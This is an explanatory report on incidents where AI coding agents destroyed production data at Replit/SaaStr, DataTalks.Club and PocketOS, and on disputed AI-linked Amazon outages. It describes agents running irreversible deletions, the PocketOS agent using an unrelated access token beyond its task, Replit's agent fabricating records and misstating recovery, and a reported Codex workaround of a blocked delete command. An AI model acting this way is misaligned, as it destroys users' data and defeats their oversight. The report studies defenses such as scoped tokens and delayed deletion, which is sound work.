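A database restored to Monday's state may not work with Tuesday's code, just as the shop's old program failed on its new columns. Replit's checkpoints address this by recording the code and the database at the same moment. Replit's *May 16, 2025* release notes introduced the history feature as "time travel", and on May 21, two months before the deletion, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described how it worked. Soto's article shows that Replit was already capturing database states before the incident, although SaaStr's account lists this among the improvements that followed.

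When a user previewed a checkpoint from three days earlier, Replit went through these steps:

1. It asked Neon for a branch of the database at the checkpoint's exact time.
2. Neon started a temporary database server for that branch, so that nothing the user did in the preview reached the live data.
3. Replit loaded the matching Git commit, built the program and connected it to the branch.

If the user then chose to roll back, Replit replaced the current database with the branch and returned the agent's memory to the same point. With its memory reset, the agent doesn't continue work assuming that later changes still exist, but anyone who wants to investigate what went wrong should save the conversation before rolling back.

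Landgraf and Soto's demonstration of a similar system keeps its list of checkpoints in a second database, because restoring the app's database to Monday would otherwise remove every later checkpoint from the list. Replit also lets users roll forward again after going back too far. Once they make a new change, the later checkpoints become a separate line of history.

### What changed when Replit separated the databases

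SaaStr's app used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr writes it never imagined. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025) that developers previously had to separate the two by hand and that Replit now did it automatically. Replit introduced the change that month as a test version for new apps, according to a summary of its post *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*.

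Older database setups lasted much longer. On December 4, 2025, Replit began hosting new development databases on its own servers instead of Neon. Old databases shared by copied apps and their originals stayed online until June 8, 2026, when Replit shut them down. Replit's *Development and production databases* still includes instructions for checking whether an app's development and live versions share a database.

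| | SaaStr's app in July 2025 | A new Replit app in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's access to live data | Can read and change it | Can only read it, from a constantly updated copy |
| What a rollback covers | Code and the shared database | Code, plus the development database if the user selects it |
| How to restore live data | The same rollback | A separate point-in-time restore |
| How far back the live data goes | Typically up to 7 days | 7 days on the Core plan, 28 on Pro and Teams |

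The separation would have prevented this deletion because it limits what the agent can do regardless of instructions in the chat. An instruction to freeze works only if the agent follows it. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it was a real freeze.

The spokesperson also said that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance". This is true only of direct commands. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the structural changes that the agent made in development to the live database. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit deletes the data in that column. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of production and waits for approval, so the protection depends partly on the user reading the warning.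 The published app, which the agent wrote, can also write to the live database. Replit's protections don't cover a database that the user connects from another company.

Separating the development and production databases has also made recovery a little harder. In July 2025 they were shared, which exposed Lemkin's data to the agent but also meant that an ordinary rollback included that data. Rollback now leaves production data unchanged. Replit's *Data recovery* says that to return a live app to an earlier moment, the user must restore the production database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

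### Point-in-time restore and its limits

The agent makes checkpoints only at certain moments, such as after finishing a feature, while point-in-time restore lets the user choose any moment in the stored history. If someone deletes the contacts at 14:05:30, the user can restore the database to its state at 14:05:29. This requires knowing when the damage happened, and a log is a better source for that than the agent's account.

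As with any restore, the user loses any data added after the chosen moment, unless someone copies back only the missing rows. This is easier in databases that can merge versions the way Git does.

Restoring an earlier version is also a poor remedy for damage that builds up slowly. The agent had been adding invented people to Lemkin's database since July 13. Restoring the version from just before the deletion would have brought back any who were still there, along with the real contacts. To remove them all this way, Lemkin would have had to go back to July 12 and lose five days of work. By July 20, a seven-day history would no longer have included that date. The Core plan today keeps seven days of history, so a user can't use this method to undo a mistake that takes ten days to notice. Moving from Pro to Core also shortens the history to seven days. A user who removes a production database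 by mistake has seven days to ask Replit's support staff to restore it.

A restore can also make an app repeat actions outside the platform. If the app emails its contacts and records this in the database, restoring the database to the previous day removes the record, and the app may send the emails again.

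## DataTalks.Club, February 2026: a wrong record of the infrastructure

On the night of February 26, 2026, Claude Code deleted the production servers, network and database behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community whose free courses in data and machine learning have drawn more than 100,000 people. Some students were in the final modules of a course at the time. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the community and runs the platform alone, had only asked the agent to clean up duplicates. The agent used a standard command, but the file that determines what this command deletes had changed shortly before.

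In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev gives an hour-by-hour account and mostly blames himself. He added details in a later interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The details of the session come only from Grigorev, because Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Nolan (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

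### How Terraform decides what to create and delete

Grigorev describes his infrastructure in text files for Terraform, an approach called infrastructure as code. These files are the configuration, and each item in them is a resource. Terraform also keeps a state file, which lists the resources it has created and the cloud provider's ID for each. For example, the state file might record that a server called `foo` in the configuration is machine `i-abcd1234`. Early prototypes had no state file and relied on labels attached to the resources, but some resources and providers don't support labels, according to *Purpose of Terraform State*, a page by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp.

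HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes the three main commands. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file, checks the listed resources with the provider, and prints the changes it would make. `terraform apply` makes those changes, creating resources that are only in the configuration and deleting those that are only in the state file. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file. None of these commands searches the provider's account for resources missing from the state file.

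Suppose a configuration asks for a network, a server and a database, and all three have been running for a year. The result of each command depends on which state file is in the folder:

| State file | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Changes nothing | Deletes the three originals |
| Missing | Creates a second network, server and database, and lists them in a new state file | Deletes the three duplicates |
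| The original, put back once the duplicates exist | Changes nothing | Deletes the three originals and leaves the duplicates running |

The configuration is the same in every row, so a reviewer who reads only the code can't tell which resources a destroy command would delete. An ordinary apply is also dangerous with a state file from an unrelated project, because it deletes every resource that the file lists but the configuration doesn't.

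By default, Terraform keeps the state file in the folder where the engineer runs it, along with one backup of the previous version. HashiCorp's *State* advises against putting the state file in version control, because it can contain secrets and two people could change it at once. Teams therefore often have a complete history of their configuration in Git but very little history of the state file, which links that configuration to real machines.

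### From a missing file to a deleted database

Grigorev wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude Code advised him to give the site a separate Terraform project. He decided to add it to the course platform's Terraform project instead so the two could share a private network, saving perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m. he started the deployment from a new laptop. He assumed the state file was in S3, AWS's file storage, but it was on his old computer. Rootly quotes him as saying he expected a plan with five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already applying the plan when he saw the number. He stopped it after it had created some duplicate resources.

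Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. He says he also warned it not to touch production and asked to see the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. Thinking the cleanup was finished, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. Claude Code unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

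Terraform checks for this kind of mistake only in the command that uploads a state file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*, it rejects a file if its "lineage" differs from that of the file it would replace, which suggests that the two describe different infrastructure, or if its serial number is lower. Unpacking an archive over the local file bypasses both checks.

The agent could not delete some of the duplicates one at a time. It said it would use `terraform destroy` instead, calling this "cleaner and simpler". This would have been a sensible way to remove the duplicates before the agent unpacked the archive, but the state file now listed the course platform, so the command would destroy that too. Grigorev writes in his account that he didn't stop the command because it seemed logical, and he says in the interview that he agreed with it.

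Before destroying anything, Terraform normally lists every resource it will destroy, with a total, and proceeds only if the user types "yes". HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure* shows that the prompt includes the words "There is no undo." Grigorev's timeline attributes the deletion to an "auto-approve" command, which skips this prompt. He had approved the agent's one-sentence description of the command without checking the list of what it would delete.

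At about 11 p.m. the course site stopped loading. Grigorev asked Claude Code where the database was, and it correctly answered that the database was gone.

He told Rootly that he would not have made this mistake by hand, because he knows what happens if you unpack a production state file into a working folder and then run destroy. This is plausible, because someone who does both steps is less likely to miss the connection between them. In this case, he knew what the archive contained but did not notice the agent unpacking it, and the agent still proposed destroy to remove duplicates that the state file no longer listed.

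### Why the snapshots disappeared too

At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because AWS made a snapshot of the database at 2 a.m. every night. But the AWS console listed no snapshots. Its event log showed that the latest one had existed, but clicking on the entry opened nothing.

According to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, deleting a database also deletes its automated backups unless the customer chooses to keep them, but manual snapshots remain. AWS support told Grigorev that the request had been to delete everything. His nightly copies were therefore not backups in the sense used earlier, since one command could delete them along with the original.

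The default settings made this more likely. Databases created in the AWS console have deletion protection on by default, and AWS refuses to delete them until somebody turns it off. Terraform's defaults are riskier. According to OpenFabr, which republishes documentation for Terraform's AWS plug-in, deletion protection is off and automated backups are removed immediately when a database is deleted. In *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab calls the backup default surprising and warns that it would hurt people "in the worst way at the worst time".

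### Rebuilding the servers and recovering the data

Grigorev opened a support ticket around midnight, then upgraded to a support plan that promised a response within an hour and added about 10 percent to his AWS bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes. They confirmed that the database and its snapshots were deleted, but they had found a snapshot on their side that he couldn't see. After a call of up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team.

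During the call, Grigorev began rebuilding the rest of the infrastructure with Terraform. This went fairly quickly, and he also merged several load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, into one. But the new database was empty, as with any Terraform rebuild.

Recovering the data took about 24 hours. On the evening of February 27, AWS made the hidden snapshot visible in Grigorev's account, and he used it to create a new database. The restored table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows, and the homework assignments were visible again. Grigorev gives no row count from before the deletion to compare this with. If the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it would have lacked anything students submitted in the next 21 hours.

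He thinks he could have worked out a recovery plan for the current course without the hidden copy, but the records of older courses, part of two and a half years of data, would have been lost for good. He had no way of knowing that AWS would have a copy. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* warns about automated backups that a customer doesn't retain: "You can't recover these backups." On the same page, AWS advises anyone who deletes a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Such a delay before permanent deletion is useful, but customers can't rely on it because AWS doesn't guarantee recovery.

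Some accidents that involved no agent have ended worse. In January 2017, an accidental deletion from GitLab's main database took its service offline for many hours. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the company never recovered changes made over six hours and 40 minutes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments.

### What the later safeguards would have stopped

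Grigorev started adding safeguards while he waited for AWS. The simplest was the separate Terraform project that Claude Code had recommended at the start. A new project is supposed to begin with an empty state file, so the first plan would have listed only the new site's resources. He would have had no duplicates to clean up and no reason to fetch the archive. He has since separated the two projects.

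Moving the state file to S3 would have prevented the first error too, because the new laptop would have used the same file as the old one. It would not stop someone from running destroy with the correct file. HashiCorp recommends turning on versioning for the S3 storage so a team can recover an earlier state file after a mistake. HashiCorp also offers locking, which is off by default and prevents two Terraform runs from changing the same state at once. Locking wouldn't have helped Grigorev, because he had only one run in progress.

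Deletion protection would have acted at the last step. He enabled it in two places:

- Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete the database. The whole destroy command would have failed, which would have saved the servers and network as well.
- AWS's own protection refuses the deletion whichever tool requests it. On its own it would have saved the database, but Terraform might still have deleted the servers.

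The two settings cover different mistakes. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that `prevent_destroy` stops working if someone removes the database's entry from the configuration, because the setting is part of that entry. An agent tidying up the configuration could therefore remove the entry and its protection in one edit, but AWS would still refuse to delete the database.

An agent with the right keys could turn off both protections from the command line. Grigorev recalls a Twitter post in which OpenAI's Codex, blocked from using a delete command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why he trusts limiting what an agent can access more than blocking particular commands.

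Backups outside Terraform would have made the outage much shorter, though they would not have prevented it. A nightly job now exports the database to S3 as files that Terraform does not manage. Had those files existed then, Grigorev could have started restoring the data at 11 p.m. without waiting for AWS. The S3 storage also keeps previous versions of deleted files. The copies would be even safer in a separate account that an agent using his normal keys couldn't reach.

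The daily restore test is the most elaborate safeguard. At about 3 a.m. a small program creates a new database from the night's automated backup. This takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then counts the rows in one table to check that the database works. Finally, the system stops the new database but keeps it, and deletes the previous day's copy.

The test alone would not have helped on February 26. The snapshot was presumably fine that morning and would have passed, since the test checks whether a backup is readable, not whether it survives the deletion of the original. To find that weakness, Grigorev would have had to create a disposable database with the same settings, delete it and look for its backups. The spare copy that the test leaves behind would have helped, because he could have started it and connected it to the rebuilt servers.

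This makes his version more useful in an emergency than the scheduled tests that AWS sells. AWS's *Restore testing* describes a service that restores either the latest backup or a random one, measures how long the restore takes, and then deletes the result. Testing random backups can, however, reveal that older copies have gone bad. GitLab now restores randomly chosen disks from its code storage and sends alerts when a backup is missing. A row count like Grigorev's would catch an empty table but could easily miss wrong values in a full one.

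His last safeguard was to stop letting agents run Terraform commands. Claude Code may generate a plan, but he reads it and runs the commands himself. This could have stopped the incident at two points, the plan with a hundred resources and the list of resources to destroy. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply exactly that plan, so only the reviewed changes run. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that destroy doesn't accept a saved plan, so a reviewed deletion has to start with `terraform plan -destroy`.

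Manual review takes time, and it works only if the reviewer reads every plan carefully. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, told Rootly that his remaining problem is overconfidence in his Terraform skills. He would use separate AWS accounts for development and production if he had a team, but considers that too much work for one person. An agent running with his keys could therefore still reach the course database.

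## PocketOS, April 2026: one API call that removed a database and its visible backups

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. As with Grigorev's database two months earlier, the hosting provider restored the data from a copy that the customer couldn't see. But this time nobody had approved the command. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database with a single request to the provider.

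*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, gives the company's account. Crane published it on April 25, before the data was recovered. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for the provider, Railway, followed after the recovery. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on what protection Railway offered at the time.

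### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. It was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered mismatched credentials. According to Crane, it decided by itself to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a storage disk attached to a service.

Other programs send requests to Railway through its API, and each request must include a token, a secret string that shows what the sender is allowed to do. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent sent a `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

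The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared from PocketOS's account too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

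It isn't clear how a staging task reached production. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the environments shared a volume ID. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment. In a later version of Railway's command-line tool, the request to detach a volume specifies an environment, but the request to delete one contains only the volume's ID. A single ID could therefore cover both staging and production, though Abdelwahab doesn't say whether it did here.

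Crane also wrote on X that the agent was in Cursor's plan mode, which is supposed to allow only reading until the user approves a plan. Some programmers on Hacker News didn't believe him, while others said they had seen agents edit files in that mode. A log of the session could show whether plan mode was on, but Crane's article includes only the final command and the agent's later explanation.

### How the data came back

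Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On April 27, Crane posted that Cooper had told him the data was back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes the post and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data".

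The data was missing for about three days, but many reports from the first days say or imply that it was lost for good, and some still circulate. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, for example, says the deletion wiped out months of data and caused a 30-hour outage. In Crane's article, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer, and by then his customers were already working from the old backup.

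The weekend still created a lot of work for PocketOS and its customers. They had presumably also entered new bookings in the three-month-old copy, and someone would have had to merge these with the recovered database. Neither side describes how this went.

### Could PocketOS have used a narrower token?

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Railway's *Public API* lists these types:

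| Type | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project |
| OAuth | What a user has approved for an outside application |

Crane was wrong about environments, since a project token covers only one. He was mostly right about operations, because the first three types limit where a token works but not what it can do there. PocketOS therefore could not have made an ordinary token that changed web addresses but couldn't delete volumes. The addresses presumably belonged to the live service, so even the narrowest suitable token would have covered production and might still have been able to delete the production volume.

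Choosing the right token type was also harder than the table suggests. A few months earlier, a customer, jjao, described in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* how an automated job that created environments kept failing with a workspace token. The fix was to use an account token, which jjao could get only by leaving the workspace field blank, a step jjao called "slightly unintuitive". Abdelwahab concedes that the form didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than it needed.

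### What the backups were

Crane says that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. Abdelwahab writes that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for everyone in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on PocketOS's screen, but he doesn't say which kind of backup the recovered data came from.

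Other statements by Railway are closer to Crane's version. After the incident, a customer asked for advice in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, and Railway replied that it was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion could no longer remove both. Railway's documentation page *Backups* contains the warning that Crane quoted. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that if customers delete a volume or project, only copies they have exported off-site will survive.

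Both accounts can be true. The scheduled copies disappeared from the customer's view along with the volume, as the documentation warned, and Railway had other data it could use. But as with AWS's hidden snapshot, a customer can't count on such a copy. Neither guide mentions disaster backups. When another customer, char-perc, asked in *Backup security / reliability* where Railway stores its backups, the pinned answer was that internal infrastructure "will not be discussed publicly".

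### What Railway told a customer eleven days earlier

A similar accident had happened on April 13, apparently without an agent. A customer had two volumes attached at the same place, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one of them with `volumeDelete`, but picked the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer then asked whether Railway had any copy from before 20:40 that evening, even a low-level snapshot from Railway's infrastructure.

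A Railway employee answered that the request "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing projects. The employee did not mention off-site disaster backups, although according to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps them for every customer.

The outcome is unknown. The employee mentioned also replying in a duplicate thread, and Railway may have found a copy later. The thread is marked "solved" only because an automatic process closed it after the replies stopped. It shows that Railway's support staff knew about the gap before the PocketOS incident and regarded it as documented behaviour. A customer who accepted the first answer might never have learned that disaster backups existed.

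### How soft deletion works

Soft deletion separates the request to delete something from the actual removal of the data. On Railway, it works roughly like this:

1. Someone asks to delete a volume. Railway marks it as pending deletion and records a time for the final removal, but leaves the data on disk.
2. The volume is no longer available for normal use, so a database that depends on it stops working and people are likely to notice.
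3. Railway emails the owner a link for restoring it.
4. If the owner uses the link in time, Railway removes the mark and the volume is usable again.
5. Otherwise Railway deletes the data permanently after 48 hours.

Deleted volumes still take up storage during the delay. In an earlier support thread, ddsna found that they counted towards a limit of ten, and could find a restore button but no way to delete them immediately. This is inconvenient for someone who is tidying up, but an agent could use an immediate-deletion command to get around the delay. Recovery also requires restoring the volume, not just reattaching it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes a team that reattached a volume in July 2026. The command reported success, but the volume was still scheduled for deletion and the team couldn't browse its files.

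In April, Railway applied this delay in the dashboard but not in the API. A staff member explained in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that the dashboard had delayed deletions for some time, while the API request that PocketOS's agent sent took effect immediately. People who had learned from the dashboard that they could undo a deletion had no reason to expect the API to behave differently unless they had read its documentation, which used the word "permanently".

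A safeguard in one interface protects only against deletions made through that interface. Railway's command-line tool shows an "Are you sure?" prompt and, if the user has turned on two-factor authentication, checks a code before sending `volumeDelete`. A program that has a token can skip the tool and send the same request directly, as the agent did. People mostly use the dashboard, while agents tend to use the command line or the API, so a delay in the dashboard alone would miss most deletions by agents. The delay has to be part of the deletion itself so that it applies however the request is sent.

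Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of the backups as well. At least one other way to lose data immediately apparently remained. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a database volume asked for help. The reply said that a *deleted* volume has a 48-hour grace period, but indicated that a *wiped* one, which loses the same data but stays in place, does not.

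### The agent's "confession" as evidence

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, run a destructive command nobody asked for, and not read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

A language model generates such an answer from its context, as it does any other text. Here the context would have included the earlier steps of the session, the rules and a question that presupposed a mistake. An apologetic list of broken rules is a likely answer to that question whatever caused the deletion, so it does not establish why the model acted. Replit's agent also confessed fluently, and it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

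Programmers on Hacker News argued over whether the model's explanation is worth anything. Some said the model has no access to what it "thought" at the time and invents a reason afterwards. Others said that people do this too, citing experiments in which patients whose brain halves had been disconnected confidently explained actions whose real cause they couldn't know. One said that models' explanations had often matched independent analysis of the same behaviour. Another noted that many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a later answer in the same session may draw on that written reasoning.

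The parts of the confession that can be checked are useful leads. The session log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and Railway's records would show whether staging and production shared a volume ID. But "I guessed" describes an inner process, which no log can confirm directly. One commenter suggested recreating the situation with fake data, running it many times, changing whatever the model blamed, and seeing whether the deletions become rarer. Neither company has published such a test. The reasoning the agent wrote before it sent the request would also be better evidence than its later explanation, though still not proof.

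### Testing the proposals against April 24

This request would have failed with a token scoped to changing web addresses. A project token for staging would probably have helped too, unless staging and production really shared a volume. Neither would have helped if the agent had found a second, broader token. One programmer on Hacker News ran Claude Code in a restricted environment and asked it to find its own API key, which it did within a couple of minutes. So a team also has to keep powerful tokens out of any folder that an agent can read. Railway's newer connection for agents, which PocketOS's agent wasn't using, leaves no token on disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share. An agent can still pick the wrong tool from the connection's fixed set, so Abdelwahab's claim that this set makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

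Crane wants destructive requests to need a step that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. Several programmers objected that an API has nowhere to type "DELETE", and that an agent would answer yes or make the second call itself. This is a good argument against confirmation inside the API, but not against a text message that the agent can't read. Even a confirmation that the agent could complete might have helped here. One programmer described building APIs that first return a list of what would be deleted and a one-time code for going ahead. If the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, a reply that named the production database might have corrected it. Teams often delete test systems automatically, though, and having a person approve each deletion would make that impractical. It would be reasonable to require human approval only for volumes that the owner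 has marked as important.

Railway's command-line tool does not let AI agents delete individual files on a volume, according to its current documentation. The documentation lists no such restriction on deleting the whole volume.

**Separate backups** would have shortened the outage without preventing it, as in Grigorev's case. With a nightly export to another provider, Crane could have restored Thursday's data on Friday afternoon and lost at most a day of bookings. About a year earlier, in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, customers had asked how to protect backups from an accidental wipe and were advised to keep a copy off-site. document8n thought needing a second provider to back up the first was excessive, but a whole provider can become unavailable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124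 billion fund that kept its data only because it had a third-party backup. A note added later reports that Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account on May 20, 2026, taking Railway offline.

**Delayed deletion** fits the PocketOS case best. The live database would still have gone down, but Crane noticed within minutes and would have had 48 hours to restore it, so the outage could have ended the same afternoon. The delay requires no judgement from the agent and works even if the agent's token has full permissions, as long as no request can shorten it. It would also have helped the customer of April 13. But it covers only the deletion of a volume. An agent with the database password could erase every row without deleting the volume, and Railway would then have no deleted volume to restore.

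## Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026: disputes over whether AI caused an outage

Amazon and the press disagree about whether AI caused outages at the company, whereas in the three previous cases nobody disputed that an agent had deleted the data. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had taken down a cloud service in December. In March the newspaper linked AI to a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon published rebuttals to both reports.

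### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the February report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Deleting and recreating a test environment can be a sensible way to repair it, but in production, users have no service until the rebuild is finished.

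According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions. These engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee described at least two outages in which engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The other outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers.

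Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". The outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the outage involving Q had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

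Amazon's rebuttal contradicts less of the report than its tone suggests. In it, Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. An opinion column, *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), states that AWS has confirmed the deletion but quotes no such confirmation. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro deleted the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, but gives no source.

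An AWS spokesperson told the columnist that the user error was the engineer's misunderstanding of their own permissions, which were broader than they thought, and not the approval of Kiro's request. AWS would not tell the columnist what Kiro had asked or what the engineer had answered. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so the engineer may have approved the deletion, approved a vaguer request, or turned the prompts off. The columnist suspects that the engineer approved a vague request. Grigorev's approval of a one-sentence description makes this plausible, but there is no public evidence for it.

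### The retail outages of March 2026

Four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a single week, according to the Financial Times. Business Insider obtained internal documents about two of them, and NDTV summarises its reporting:

- On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents named Q as one of the triggers.
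- On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Someone had deployed a change to production without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the March 5 outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The outage accounts for 98 percent of the orders lost in these two incidents, and none of the reported details connect it with AI.

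The dispute started with a briefing document for an operations meeting on March 10. The document described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a large part of the system, and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. According to Techzine, it also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg credits this detail to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, while Nolan credits CNBC. No published account gives the reason for the deletion, and whoever made it may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a wrong one.

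Amazon replied on March 11 that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that Amazon's systems had let the error spread further than it should have. This is probably the March 2 incident, since the documents named Q in connection with it, but Amazon has not said so. Roytburg quotes the post as reading "an agent", which suggests a program that acted, but the version on Amazon's site reads "an AI tool", and here the tool only gave advice.

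Amazon also wrote that the cause of this outage was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of an engineer following advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated wiki page. An engineer who read the page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed that the page was old. Amazon doesn't say whether the tool showed the engineer where the advice came from.

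### Did Amazon introduce a rule for AI-assisted changes?

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026) and repeated in its post that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

Business Insider's documents describe a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers needed two people to review each change. They also had to record the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and Amazon's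 denial.

The two are compatible, because the reported controls depend on which system an engineer changes, not on whether AI helped. An engineer editing the checkout page would have needed two reviewers with or without AI. Some later accounts miss this distinction. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, presents extra senior reviews for AI-assisted changes as Amazon's response and doesn't mention the denial.

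A rule based on the system also fits the evidence better. In the largest outage, the reported failure was a skipped approval process, and a rule for AI-assisted changes would have missed it if no AI was involved. With a rule based on the system, no one has to decide how much help from a model makes a change "AI-assisted".

### What "caused by AI" can mean

An AI model can write a change, propose it or execute it without doing all three. A person might deploy code that a model wrote, or type a command that a model recommended. Two other questions are which permission allowed the change and which check would have stopped it. At DataTalks.Club, for example, the agent proposed the destroy command and ran it, Grigorev agreed to it, his keys allowed it, and nobody had turned on deletion protection.

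The table covers the Cost Explorer outage and the one retail outage in which Amazon says an AI tool was involved.

| Question | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Retail outage, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the change? | Not public; possibly Kiro | Not AI, according to Amazon |
| Who proposed it? | Kiro, according to the Financial Times' sources | Not public; an AI tool gave advice that led to it |
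| Who executed it? | Kiro, according to the same sources | An engineer, according to Amazon |
| Which permission allowed it? | The engineer's role, which Amazon says was too broad | Not public |
| Which check was missing? | A second person's approval | Some limit on how far one error could spread; details not public |

In the Cost Explorer case, the newspaper's sources focus on who proposed and executed the deletion, while Amazon focuses on the permission that allowed it, so both accounts could be entirely correct.

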